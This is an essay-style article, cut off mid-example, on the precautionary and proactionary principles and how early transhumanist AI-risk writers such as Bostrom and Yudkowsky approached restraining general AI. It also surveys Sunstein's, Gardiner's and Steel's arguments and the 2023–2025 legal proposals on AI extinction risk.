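# The precautionary and proactionary principles, and the early debate on restraining general AI

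## Background: new technologies, transhumanists and the first AI-risk writers

The precautionary principle and the proactionary principle are rival rules for governing a new technology before anyone knows how dangerous it is. The precautionary principle developed in environmental law and holds that lack of scientific certainty about a harm is no reason to put off measures against it. Its stronger versions also require innovators to prove that their technology is safe. Max More, a British-born philosopher, wrote the proactionary principle in 2004 as a reply. It presumes that people are free to innovate. Whoever wants a restriction bears the burden of proof, so they lose if the evidence is inconclusive, and they must also take into account the losses the restriction would cause.

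In the same years a handful of writers began to argue that a machine with human intelligence or better might wipe out humanity, but they did not call for a halt to the research. Several of them knew More, wrote to the same mailing lists and shared his hopes for technology, so his side of the quarrel over precaution may explain why. Testing that explanation requires, in part, establishing the dates and who was talking to whom. Even if the quarrel influenced them a great deal, they could still have had good reasons not to call for a halt.

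### Risk and uncertainty

Economists often follow Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) in using "risk" when people know the odds and "uncertainty" when they don't. A roulette player faces risk, because a European wheel has 37 pockets and a bet on a single number loses 36 times in 37 over the long run. An insurer knows the odds of a fire nearly as well from records of past fires. In 2000, nobody had a comparable way to calculate the chance that a self-copying machine, not yet invented, would one day escape into the wild.

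When the odds are known, deciding whether to guard against a risk is mostly arithmetic. If a house worth $200,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down this year, the expected loss is $200, and a safeguard that removes the danger for less than that is worth buying. Under uncertainty, the probability is unknown, so the expected loss can't be calculated. One can use a considered guess, or adopt a rule that settles who gets their way while the probability is unknown. The precautionary and proactionary principles are essentially such rules, with opposite defaults.

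The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote much of the early literature on catastrophic technology, argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that a decision has to rest on the best subjective estimate available at the time, and that a danger nobody can assess objectively is still a risk in the subjective sense. His example is the first atomic bomb test, which some people feared might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom counts the test as a risk because, given what was known then, the chance was above zero. The trouble with this approach is that a guess looks the same as a measured frequency once both are in a calculation. Bostrom was open about how uncertain his own guesses were. He ranked the ways humanity might go extinct only roughly by likelihood, and offered the ranking as something to argue about.

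### Why biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI came up together

Around 2000 the label "emerging technologies" took in biotechnology, nanotechnology, AI and the enhancement of human beings. Bostrom's ranking shows how closely people associated them. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology comes first, nuclear war second, and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, with an engineered germ just behind it. (Third place goes to the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off.)

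Nanotechnology in these debates usually meant the tiny machines that the engineer Eric Drexler described in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which would build things atom by atom and might also copy themselves. By the mid-2000s, research under the same name was attracting billions of dollars worldwide, but little of it resembled Drexler's vision, as Bostrom (2005) acknowledged in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, thought that non-biological machines of this kind were impossible. Bostrom replied that no published technical critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning, but he did not claim that anyone had built such a machine.

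Biotechnology, by contrast, was already in use in laboratories. In Bostrom's main example, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice altered the mousepox virus and accidentally created a strain that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. They soon published the work in the open literature. Bostrom worried that someone might alter human smallpox in the same way, and that nobody could contain knowledge from open research, however dangerous it was.

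Several things made it natural to treat these fields as one problem. Viruses copy themselves, Drexler's nanomachines might do the same, and programs cost almost nothing to copy. Bostrom pointed out that destructive nanotechnology, unlike nuclear weapons, would not need rare isotopes or a large plant that inspectors could find. He also thought destructive nanomachines would be considerably easier to build than defences against them, so the world would probably be vulnerable for a time. People expected each field to speed up the others. Nanomachines might map a human brain well enough for a computer to emulate it, and intelligent machines would accelerate research of every kind. Nanomedicine might one day end the fear of engineered disease. In 2000, Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought the grouping to a wide public in a magazine essay that proposed giving up the most dangerous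 lines of research.

The grouping blurred a difference that matters for any rule about restraint. A regulator in 2000 could inspect a genetics laboratory, but Drexler's assemblers and human-level machines did not exist, so a regulator who wanted to prevent them would have had to guess which research would lead to them.

### General AI as a forecast

General AI means a machine able to do the full range of human intellectual work. Writers of the period used several names for it, including "strong AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). The term AGI was in use by 2002, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young American writer, was writing *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) for a planned book with the full phrase in its title. He also used "seed AI" for a system built to improve its own design. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described the aim of the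 whole field as a "human-equivalent or transhuman mind". "Friendly AI" was his term for a system that acts to benefit people and not to harm them, and that stays that way as it improves itself, perhaps far beyond the human level.

General AI did not exist in the late 1990s and early 2000s. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could only play chess. Other programs took dictation, with many errors, or filtered junk mail. In 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA offered a million dollars for a driverless vehicle that could cross a stretch of desert, and the best entrant covered less than eight miles of a course of more than 140. Bostrom (2000) conceded in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* that half a century of computing had produced "nothing that even resembles an intelligent machine" in the general sense, and that perhaps it never would.

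Bostrom argued for taking the prospect seriously anyway, starting with hardware. Estimates of the brain's processing power ranged from 100 million to 100 billion MIPS (millions of instructions per second). In 2000, a good personal computer ran at about a thousand MIPS and the fastest supercomputer at about 10 million. IBM expected its next machine, Blue Gene, to pass a billion around 2005. The top estimate was a hundred times higher, which would take between six and seven doublings, or a little over thirteen years at a cautious two years per doubling. Bostrom therefore concluded that the leading supercomputer would match even the highest estimate before 2019.

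Software was the weaker half of Bostrom's argument, and he admitted that it was harder to analyse. Human beings show that the problem has a solution, and he sketched two ways of copying it. Neuroscientists might learn enough about the brain's learning rules to build a system that starts out like a toddler and needs teaching. Or the nanomachines of the previous section might take apart a frozen brain, record every connection and let a computer run the result, without anyone having to understand how thinking works. These arguments support the possibility of such software but give very little indication of when it might arrive. Bostrom's conclusion was correspondingly modest. When critics responded, he restated it in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously* as a "substantial probability" that machines would outsmart humans within fifty years.

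The forecast was alarming because machines might not stop at human level. The British statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so its successors would improve in an "intelligence explosion". In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge developed the idea as the "technological singularity", and predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Bostrom was less sure about the explosion, because improvements might get harder to find. But he thought that faster chips alone would make a human-level machine far more capable than us. Seven doublings in fourteen years would make it more than a hundred times as fast. He added that such a machine would make its own plans, and so would be an agent and not merely a tool.

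### The transhumanists and their mailing lists

Most of the people who took this forecast seriously in the 1990s were transhumanists. Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including ageing and death. Bostrom credits More with the first definition of the word in its modern sense. More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992 ("extropy" is a playful opposite of "entropy"). The Institute held conferences, but Bostrom thinks its email list, the Extropians list, probably mattered more, and that many people first met transhumanist ideas there.

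More's version of transhumanism had five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. The last, a term from free-market economics, means order that arises without central direction, and it gave the early movement what Bostrom calls a clear libertarian flavour. By 2003, More had replaced it with "open society", which opposes authoritarian control but is less tied to markets. The Institute's online summit produced the proactionary principle the following year, so the principle was not necessarily just libertarianism applied to technology.

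In 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce set up a second organisation, the World Transhumanist Association, which was meant to be politically broader and more academic. The mission statement in Bostrom's *Announcement* (1998) included making transhumanism "a mainstream academic discipline" and raising awareness of "the benefits, but also the risks" of the technologies involved. But the two groups overlapped. Max More contributed to the Association's founding FAQ, and three of the five people Bostrom thanked for comments on his 2000 essay (Hal Finney, Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg) appear in his history among the regulars around the Extropy Institute.

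Yudkowsky came from the same circles. In 1999 he started a restricted mailing list for "Singularitarians" to help with "the common goal of reaching the Singularity", as he put it in the announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians*. On 1 January 2000 he posted a plan for getting there to several lists, including the Extropians', according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The first message on another of his lists, SL4, was posted that February. SL4 is named after his scale of "shock levels", which grades people by the most extreme technology they can contemplate calmly. In Nanotech Now's summary, level zero is the modern world, level three is nanotechnology or human-equivalent AI, and level four is the Singularity.

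*My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a short memoir by a former member, describes SL4 as an offshoot of the Extropians list. General AI was the main subject there, and members argued over whether it would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous. The split was friendly enough that the Extropy Institute lent its server for SL4's first live chat in February 2002. Yudkowsky (2002) thanked the institute in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*.

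Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. MIRI now says its original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and that Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that such a machine would not automatically share human values. According to Timelines, however, the Institute's stated purpose in its tax filings from 2000 onwards was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The two accounts are consistent if the Institute wrote its first annual filing after Yudkowsky had begun to change his mind. Either way, the Institute at first still wanted to build such a machine despite its concern about safety. MIRI now calls for a stop to all AI development until someone works out how to give such a machine the right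 values.

### Existential risk

Bostrom supplied the later debate's central term, "existential risk". He sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and a thinning ozone layer is global and endurable. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

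That definition covers more than extinction. It also includes what Bostrom calls "crunches", in which human life continues but humanity permanently loses the chance to develop into something greater. On this scheme, a thirty-year pause in some technology would be endurable, however much it harmed the people who lived through it, but a permanent ban that closed off the development Bostrom hoped for would be an existential catastrophe. Someone who doesn't share the transhumanist view of human potential has much less reason to classify such a ban that way, so the definition is slightly biased against permanent prohibition before any argument about AI begins.

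### Chronology

The Rio, Wingspread and European Commission texts below are statements of the precautionary principle. *Creating Friendly AI* came three years before More's proactionary principle. According to Timelines, Yudkowsky wrote his 2008 chapter in 2005, a year after More's principle.

- 1992: Rio Declaration
- 1998: Wingspread Statement
- 2000: European Commission, *Communication on the Precautionary Principle*
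- 2000: Bill Joy, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*
- 2001: Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI*
- 2002: Nick Bostrom, *Existential Risks*
- 2004: Max More, the proactionary principle
- 2008: Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*

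## What the precautionary principle says, and the charge that it forbids everything

"Precautionary principle" translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*. *Vorsorge* literally means "forecaring", according to *Precautionary Principle FAQs* from the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American group that campaigns for the principle. The word therefore has more to do with planning ahead than with prohibition. West Germany founded its environmental policy on the idea in the mid-1970s, when forests were damaged and seas polluted. Officials suspected particular emissions but could not prove the connection, and proof was likely to come only after the damage, so *Vorsorge* gave them grounds to act on suspicion.

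### The official texts

The United Nations adopted a version of the principle in 1982, in its World Charter for Nature. Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, quotes its clause that where "potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". The clause ends a passage about activities likely to pose a significant risk to nature, whose proponents have to show that the benefits outweigh the damage. Read without that context, it would stop nearly everything, since nobody fully understands the effects of anything new. In 1987 the governments around the North Sea adopted a narrower version, agreeing that they might need to act on the most dangerous substances entering that sea before scientists had clearly established cause and effect.

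The best-known version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, from 1992. Under it, when damage to the environment would be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" for putting off "cost-effective measures". States apply this "according to their capabilities", which makes allowance for poor countries. A government can't decline to act merely because scientists are still arguing, but it can decline for other reasons, such as that the measure costs too much or that the damage would be minor and reversible.

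In January 1998 SEHN brought scientists, officials, lawyers, labour activists and environmental campaigners together at Wingspread, a conference centre in Racine, Wisconsin. The resulting *Wingspread Statement* covers any activity that "raises threats of harm" to people's health or the environment, and calls for precautionary measures even if scientists have not fully established some of the causal links. The harm need not be serious or irreversible, and the measures need not be cost-effective. "The proponent of an activity, rather than the public," bears the burden of proof. The statement also calls for an open, democratic process that includes the people who might be harmed, and an examination of "the full range of alternatives, including no action".

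The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* followed two years later, in 2000, and is closer to a manual. The European treaty prescribed the principle only once, for the environment, and did not define it. The Commission extended it to human, animal and plant health. The Commission also had to reassure trading partners, and one of its stated aims was to stop governments from using the principle as "a disguised form of protectionism".

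Under the European Commission's procedure, officials must first identify a potentially dangerous effect and obtain as complete a scientific evaluation of it as possible. The principle applies only if the evaluation can't determine the risk with enough certainty. How much risk to accept is then a political choice, and doing nothing is one of the options. Officials who do act can fund research, inform the public, restrict a product or ban it. They have to treat similar risks alike, compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting, and revise the measure as evidence comes in. Measures "must not aim at zero risk". A total ban may be disproportionate in some cases, though it may be the only possible response in others.

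The European Commission took a middle position on the burden of proof. European law already treated medicines, pesticides and food additives as hazardous until the manufacturer had done the scientific work to show otherwise. Officials could make the same demand of other producers case by case, but the Commission wrote that this "cannot be made a general rule".

### Four ways for a version to be strong

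In *Dimensions of the Precautionary Principle* (1999), the Swedish philosopher Per Sandin proposed a way to compare such texts. He found that most versions fit a single template: if there is a threat, and the threat is uncertain, then some kind of action is mandatory. The template has four dimensions that a drafter can adjust: how bad the possible harm has to be (threat), how much evidence of it there has to be (uncertainty), what people then have to do (action), and how binding the instruction is (command). A version becomes stronger if it counts smaller harms, accepts weaker evidence, prescribes harsher measures or replaces "may" with "must".

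After quoting Wingspread in *The Proactionary Principle*, More adds what he calls an alternative formulation, by far the most severe of the four versions. Under it, we should "permit no new technology to be developed", and allow no new productive activity, unless "we can scientifically prove that no harm" to health or the environment will result. The four versions compare as follows on Sandin's dimensions.

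| Version | Threat | Uncertainty | Action | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Lack of full scientific certainty | Cost-effective measures | Uncertainty is no reason to postpone them |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Some causal links not fully established | Unspecified precautions; proponent bears the burden of proof | Measures "should be taken" |
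| European Commission, 2000 | Effects that may breach the chosen level of protection | Evaluation cannot settle the risk | Anything from research to a ban, in proportion and open to revision | Officials decide, and may decide not to act |
| More's extreme formulation | Any harm at all | Anything short of proof of safety | Prohibition, including of development | Absolute |

The Rio text uses the mandatory "shall", but only to limit the reasons a government may give. Sandin and several colleagues later called such versions "argumentative", in contrast to "prescriptive" versions, which direct people to do something. Wingspread is prescriptive, although the "precautionary measures" it calls for could be anything from a warning label to a ban.

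Writers disagree about which of these features makes a version "strong". More calls a version strong if it leaves out the condition that the harm be serious or irreversible, so he counts both Wingspread and the extreme formulation as strong. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011), the American law professor Noah Sachs keeps a threshold of "serious threats" and calls his version strong because the proponent has to overcome a presumption in favour of regulation. In *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (2023), the philosophers Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar call a version strong if the possibility of severe damage justifies measures regardless of cost or likelihood. So a critic can refute "the strong principle" in one sense without refuting it in the others.

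### One invention under three versions

Suppose a company engineers a soil bacterium that supplies wheat with nitrogen, so farmers need much less fertiliser. In greenhouse trials, the bacterium passes its new gene to a wild soil species in 2 pots out of 40. If that happened in open fields, the gene might spread into wild grassland, and nobody could remove it. Ecologists disagree about whether it would do any damage there.

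The possible damage is irreversible, so under the Rio Declaration the government may not use disagreement among ecologists as a reason to dismiss it. It has to consider cost-effective measures, such as a bare strip around each field or a strain that dies without a nutrient the farmer supplies. If no measure is worth its cost, the government can let the release go ahead. The company does not have to prove anything.

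Under Wingspread, the result from the two pots is enough for some precaution straight away, and the company has to make its case in public. The statement sets no standard of proof, so it isn't clear how strong that case must be. One panel might accept three seasons of fenced trials, and another might keep asking for more. But the panel would also have to look at alternatives, including leaving things as they are, so it would give at least some attention to the harm from refusing the bacterium. Farmers would keep spreading ordinary fertiliser, which washes into rivers and feeds algal blooms.

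Even if all 40 pots had stayed clean, the trial would not have satisfied the extreme formulation. If the true rate of gene transfer were 7 per cent, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no transfer in 40 pots (0.93 to the power of 40 is roughly 0.05), so the trial could not rule out that rate with much confidence. After 4,000 clean pots, the rate that could not be ruled out would be about one in 1,300, which would still mean a lot of transfers across a farming region. No number of trials would bring it to zero. The company could not even run the trials, because the formulation forbids developing the technology until it has been proved safe.

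### Who held the extreme version

More gives no source for the extreme formulation, and it is hard to find anyone who seriously defended it. The conveners of the Wingspread meeting did not defend it. SEHN's *The Precautionary Principle* (1998), published two months after the meeting, calls for action when substantial evidence gives good reason to suspect harm. An explanation of the Wingspread statement that the West Virginia Highlands Conservancy printed the same year comes closer. It requires proponents to prove the "harmlessness" of a new technology, but only once there is a "reasonable suspicion" of harm.

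Other campaigners asked for zero emissions of particular substances, not for limits on every invention. Greenpeace's *Precaution and innovation* (2011) praises a "zero-emissions" approach to chemicals with known hazardous properties, such as the target for countries around the north-east Atlantic to end discharges of them by 2020. The closest wording to a demand covering every invention is a remark attributed to the American environmentalist David Brower, that all technology should be "assumed guilty until proven innocent", but this is a slogan with no account of what would count as proof.

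Journalists did describe the principle in extreme terms. Butterflies and Wheels' *The precautionary principle* quotes two newspaper definitions from May 2003 and treats them as a popular misconception. One is "Nothing should ever be done until it has been proved safe". More was attacking something that people took the principle to mean, but that meaning doesn't appear in the treaties or in the work of the principle's academic defenders.

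### Sunstein's paralysis argument

Sunstein thinks the strong principle should be abandoned because it "leads in no direction at all". This objection is more serious than the complaint that precaution goes too far. His argument has four premises.

1. In its strong form, the principle calls for regulation of whatever creates a risk to health or the environment, even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely.
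2. Leaving an activity unregulated creates such a risk. (That is why people wanted to regulate it.)
3. Regulating it creates such a risk too.
4. The principle contains no rule for deciding which risk matters more.

The principle therefore forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. Sunstein writes in a later essay, *Precautions & nature*, that the principle "condemns the very steps that it requires".

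The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is easy to support. A country that forbids nuclear power may burn more coal. An agency that holds back a new medicine for more tests spares some patients its side effects and leaves others without treatment. If the government keeps the nitrogen bacterium in the greenhouse, fertiliser will continue to run into the rivers.

Sunstein argues that many people think the principle gives clear advice because they look at only some of the risks, and he uses behavioural psychology to explain which ones. People feel losses more keenly than gains of the same size, so a new harm worries them more than a cure that never arrives. They tend to believe that nature is benign. They notice hazards that come easily to mind, fix on a bad outcome without asking how probable it is, and overlook the knock-on effects of regulation. This explains how a paralysing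 rule could seem usable, but whether the rule is paralysing depends on the four premises alone.

The argument works against the extreme formulation, which no policy could satisfy. It doesn't apply to the Rio Declaration, because Principle 15 doesn't require anyone to regulate all risks, and Sunstein counts Rio among the weak versions "to which no reasonable person could object". It also doesn't apply to the European Commission, whose officials have to compare acting with not acting before choosing.

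Taken literally, almost every activity "raises threats of harm", so whether the Wingspread statement leads to paralysis depends on whether a restriction counts as an activity. If it does, the government is the proponent of the restriction and has to prove it safe, and Sunstein's conclusion follows. If it doesn't, the statement avoids paralysis only by leaving the harm that restrictions do out of the test. The clause about alternatives softens this, since a panel that looks at "no action" has to notice what would be lost by doing nothing. The statement gives no guidance on how to weigh what the panel finds.

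Sachs defends a strong principle by pointing to laws that already work this way. In the United States, a company has to convince the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. The burden of proof is on the company, yet the agency approves dozens of drugs a year, many with unpleasant side effects. Sachs argues that a strong principle doesn't require eliminating all risk, and that a proponent could even meet the burden by showing that the benefits exceed the costs.

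This is a good answer to the charge of paralysis, because a rule that produces decisions every week does not forbid everything. It is a weaker answer to Sunstein's underlying worry, because patients may still die while a drug waits for approval, and the approval system can run smoothly without anyone counting those deaths. Sachs also accepts that the strong principle is not a framework for every risk.

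### Gardiner: maximin, but only sometimes

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner took a different approach in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He began with maximin, a rule from decision theory under which one chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose that releasing the bacterium is worth 10 if it is harmless and −100 if it isn't, while keeping it in the greenhouse is worth 0 either way. The worst outcomes are −100 and 0, so under maximin one keeps the bacterium in the greenhouse.

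Maximin is a bad general rule because it ignores probability. Someone who followed it would choose the greenhouse even if the chance of harm were one in a million. On the same figures, anyone who weighs outcomes by their probability would release the bacterium as long as the chance of harm was below one in eleven. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out that a person who followed maximin would stay in a miserable job at home rather than take a wonderful one in another city, because the plane might crash.

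Gardiner's solution was to limit maximin to cases that meet three conditions, which the philosopher John Rawls had set out for a different purpose. The decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, they must care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner added that these outcomes must be realistic possibilities, since otherwise anyone could block anything by imagining a disaster.

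The bacterium example shows how much the conditions restrict the rule. In a rich country with plenty of grain, the bacterium would make farming cheaper, and people might well give that up to protect their grassland. In a country where fertiliser is scarce and harvests fail, it would provide food, so the second condition isn't met and maximin doesn't apply. It seems right to treat the same risk differently in these two cases.

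Gardiner's version also escapes Sunstein's charge because it compares options. The strong principle tests each option separately, so every option can fail, whereas maximin ranks the options against each other, so at least one always comes out on top. But maximin can't help when the worst outcome is equally bad whatever one does. Bostrom rejected it for existential risks for this reason, since some chance of extinction remains under every policy. Gardiner's requirement of realism helps here, because a merely conceivable catastrophe on one side no longer cancels out a realistic one on the other. But people then have to agree on what is realistic, and in a dispute about a new technology that is often what they disagree about.

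### Steel: the precaution has to pass its own test

Daniel Steel, another philosopher, met the paralysis argument more directly in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). For Steel, a usable version of the principle specifies how strong the evidence has to be, how bad the harm has to be, and which precaution follows. He also requires proportionality, which has two components. Consistency means that the version must not also recommend against the precaution it recommends. Efficiency means that, among the precautions that pass this test, the less costly one is preferable.

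Suppose a version of the principle requires the government to ban anything that could permanently damage a wild ecosystem by a scientifically plausible mechanism. The bacterium qualifies, but banning it means using more fertiliser. If fertiliser run-off could also permanently damage a lake by a plausible mechanism, the same rule counts against the ban, so the ban fails the consistency test. The government can then raise the standard of evidence so that only the better-supported danger counts, or look for a different precaution, such as the strain that dies without its special nutrient, which keeps the fertiliser savings and stops the gene from spreading. If the lakes turn out not to be at risk, both the ban and the special strain are consistent, and on grounds of efficiency the government should choose whichever costs less.

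Steel in effect accepts that restrictions carry risks, but argues that this produces a contradiction only if the risks on both sides meet the same standard of evidence and severity, which they often don't. The method still depends on judgement, since two people can choose different standards and both be consistent. Similarly, *Precaution and Ethics* (Munthe 2017), a report for a Swiss government committee on biotechnology, includes "non-paradoxicality" and proportionality among the elementary requirements for a sound ethics of precaution.

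A moral argument also supports treating harm and benefit differently. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar borrow the example of Russian roulette from earlier writers. A person who thinks the risk worthwhile may play alone, but may not play with the gun at someone else's head, however small the chance of a shot and however large the prize. Both philosophers agree with critics that good decisions don't always put safety ahead of gains, and note that heroes often rightly put gains first. They instead base the principle on the political fact that societies want to avoid imposing serious risks on people who have not consented, while also pursuing their other goals. Consent alone does not answer Sunstein's objection, because hungry people did not consent to the ban on the crop either. But it explains why someone might care more about a harm that one party inflicts on another than about an equally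 large benefit that fails to appear.

The charge that the principle forbids everything therefore fails against Rio and the Commission's version. It also fails against a strong version like Sachs's, provided that version keeps its threshold of serious threats and lets a technology's proponent argue from its benefits. Gardiner's and Steel's versions were designed to avoid the charge, and Wingspread avoids it only when read with its conveners' later explanations. None of these versions would have halted a technology merely because it was new, and applying any of them requires evidence about the danger and the costs of the restriction.

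### Extinction risk from AI, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful AI systems for six months. According to the letter, such systems should be developed only "once we are confident" that their effects will be positive and their risks manageable. This assigns the burden of proof much as Wingspread did, but applies it during development, before there is a product to sell. The laboratories did not pause. In October 2025 the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable. This set a high standard of proof, whereas the Wingspread participants had not specified one.

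Three law professors in Hong Kong, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), make the fullest legal argument. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, they argue that states already have an international obligation to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They accept that scientists don't agree on the probability, but say the alarm among leading experts is enough to meet the Rio threshold of "threats of serious or irreversible damage", so the lack of certainty is no excuse for inaction. They draw a comparison with small island states in the climate negotiations of 1991, when Vanuatu's ambassador said of conclusive evidence, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

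The argument works only if the principle applies beyond the environment, and the law on that point is unsettled. Druzin and colleagues point to treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, trade rules on food safety, and European court rulings that extend precaution to public health. But they also cite a World Trade Organization panel that found in 2006 that no international court had yet authoritatively recognised the principle as general or customary law, and a scholar who thinks it applies only to the environment.

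Druzin and colleagues also have to show that the principle obliges states to act, when many lawyers think it only permits them to. On the permissive reading, a state that restricts AI can invoke precaution if trading partners complain. To support the stronger reading, they rely partly on a 2011 opinion about mining the deep seabed. The judges connected precaution to the general duty of due diligence, and held that states have to take appropriate measures once there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Applied to AI, that would mean assessing the danger, supervising developers and cooperating with other governments, all of which a state could do without halting any development.

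International human rights courts and committees already hear right-to-life cases against governments, whereas it might be hard to find a tribunal with the power to rule on the precautionary principle and AI. Human rights law binds states, not private companies, but states have a positive duty to protect people from threats to life, including threats that do not come from human beings. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty to a natural disaster. So a government could be in breach of this duty for failing to supervise a private laboratory.

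Druzin and colleagues go well beyond existing law on the burden of proof. They concede that reversing the burden does not yet have enough international support, and they cite the International Court of Justice, which declined in 2010 to infer a reversal from a precautionary approach. But they think regulators should keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand the potential adverse effects, including the existential threat. This is close to the extreme formulation, applied to one technology. Nobody fully understands the effects of any powerful product, so the standard would amount to a ban on selling AI. It would not ban building AI, so it would apply too late if the danger comes from a system that escapes control in the laboratory.

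Opponents argue from costs and benefits. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, contrasts the certainty of large benefits from AI with the lack of consensus about existential risk, and would postpone regulation aimed at that risk until regulators know more. Rio's Principle 15 rules out waiting because the evidence is incomplete, but it allows declining a measure because it costs too much. Druzin and colleagues also cite Sunstein against the opponents who rely on him. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein accepted an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks whose probabilities nobody can assign, and recommended a large margin of safety in such cases, which is close to Gardiner's position.

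The harder question is whether the official versions cover the risk of extinction from AI. Under guidance from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, the principle is "not intended to apply to hypothetical effects or imaginary risk" and must be based on a scientific examination. The European Commission was less strict, and wanted officials to consider the views of a minority of scientists if that minority was credible and reputable. The experts who worry about extinction today would meet that standard. Meeting it would have been much harder in 2000, when the argument came from a few writers outside the AI profession and there was no system to examine.

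Steel's consistency requirement also applies to any halt justified by the risk of extinction. The cures and growth lost to a halt could be enormous, but losing them would not be extinction, so a version of the principle that applies only to plausible threats to human survival can recommend a halt without also forbidding it. That version would forbid the halt too if the halt itself could plausibly lead to extinction, for instance by leaving people to face engineered plagues or destructive nanomachines without the help of a friendly superintelligence. Several early AI-risk writers believed something very like this.

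## What the proactionary principle says

In October 2003, US President George W. Bush's bioethics council released the report *Beyond Therapy*. *Beyond Therapy* expressed unease about using biotechnology to make healthy people stronger, happier or longer-lived. The Extropy Institute responded with an online conference, the Vital Progress Summit, and More's proactionary principle came out of it.

### The summit of February 2004

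The institute's president, Natasha Vita-More, chaired the summit, which ran from 15 to 29 February. The Extropy Institute (2004) announced that speakers would counter *Beyond Therapy* and discuss how "anti-biotech activists and Luddites" were using the precautionary principle to turn people against medical research. The organisers hoped to produce a short response to the precautionary principle, a statement of policy and values to set against the council's, and resources for internet users. According to the Extropy Institute's *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release*, keynote participants would write statements, "catalyst" participants would debate them and add their own comments, and everyone else could join in.

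The Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits* names thirteen keynote participants. They included Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research; the inventor Ray Kurzweil; Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, which promoted Drexler's kind of nanotechnology; the ageing researchers Aubrey de Grey and Roy Walford; and Ronald Bailey of *Reason*, a libertarian magazine. None of the thirteen was known for defending the precautionary principle. Kurzweil may have sounded the most worried. His *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit* (2004) called technology a "double-edged sword" that brings "new and salient dangers" along with longer lives.

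The subject was biotechnology and ageing, and Yudkowsky was not a keynote participant. The institute had already discussed the dangers of AI at its 2001 conference, where he sat on a panel called "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence". The Singularity Institute was one of the conference's sponsors.

That May, More published version 1.0 of the principle under his own name as a draft for public comment. He said he had based it largely on the summit's keynote statements and discussions.

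### From seven components to ten

More kept revising the text for years.

| Version | Components | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2004 | Seven | |
| 1.2, July 2005 | Ten, though the introduction announces nine | Adds openness, simplicity and a date for review; spells out how to forecast |
| Draft, November 2005 | Ten | Adds respect for tradeoffs; merges two components that rank threats |
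| Essay, March 2008 | Ten | Drops the priority of human life over other species; restrictions must be as narrow as possible while still working |

The most important change is in the opening lines. In version 1.0, More wrote that the value of innovation implies "several imperatives when restrictive measures are proposed", so the text was a list of requirements for people who wanted to restrict something. By July 2005, he had replaced the imperatives with responsibilities for those considering whether to "develop, deploy, or restrict" a technology. This gave innovators duties too, but did not shift the burden of proof.

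When More posted the November draft to the institute's mailing list, he said it was the centre of a book he was halfway through writing. In *The Proactionary Principle (March 2008)*, he decided that the exact wording mattered less than the ideas, and offered a one-line version: "Progress should not bow to fear, but should proceed with eyes wide open." Another version became a chapter of *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), which he edited with Vita-More.

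### The components as steps in a decision

More doesn't say in what order to use his components, but they make a workable procedure if arranged in the order a decision-maker would need them. Suppose the government is considering banning the invented soil bacterium that supplies wheat with nitrogen and that passed its gene to a wild species in 2 of 40 greenhouse pots.

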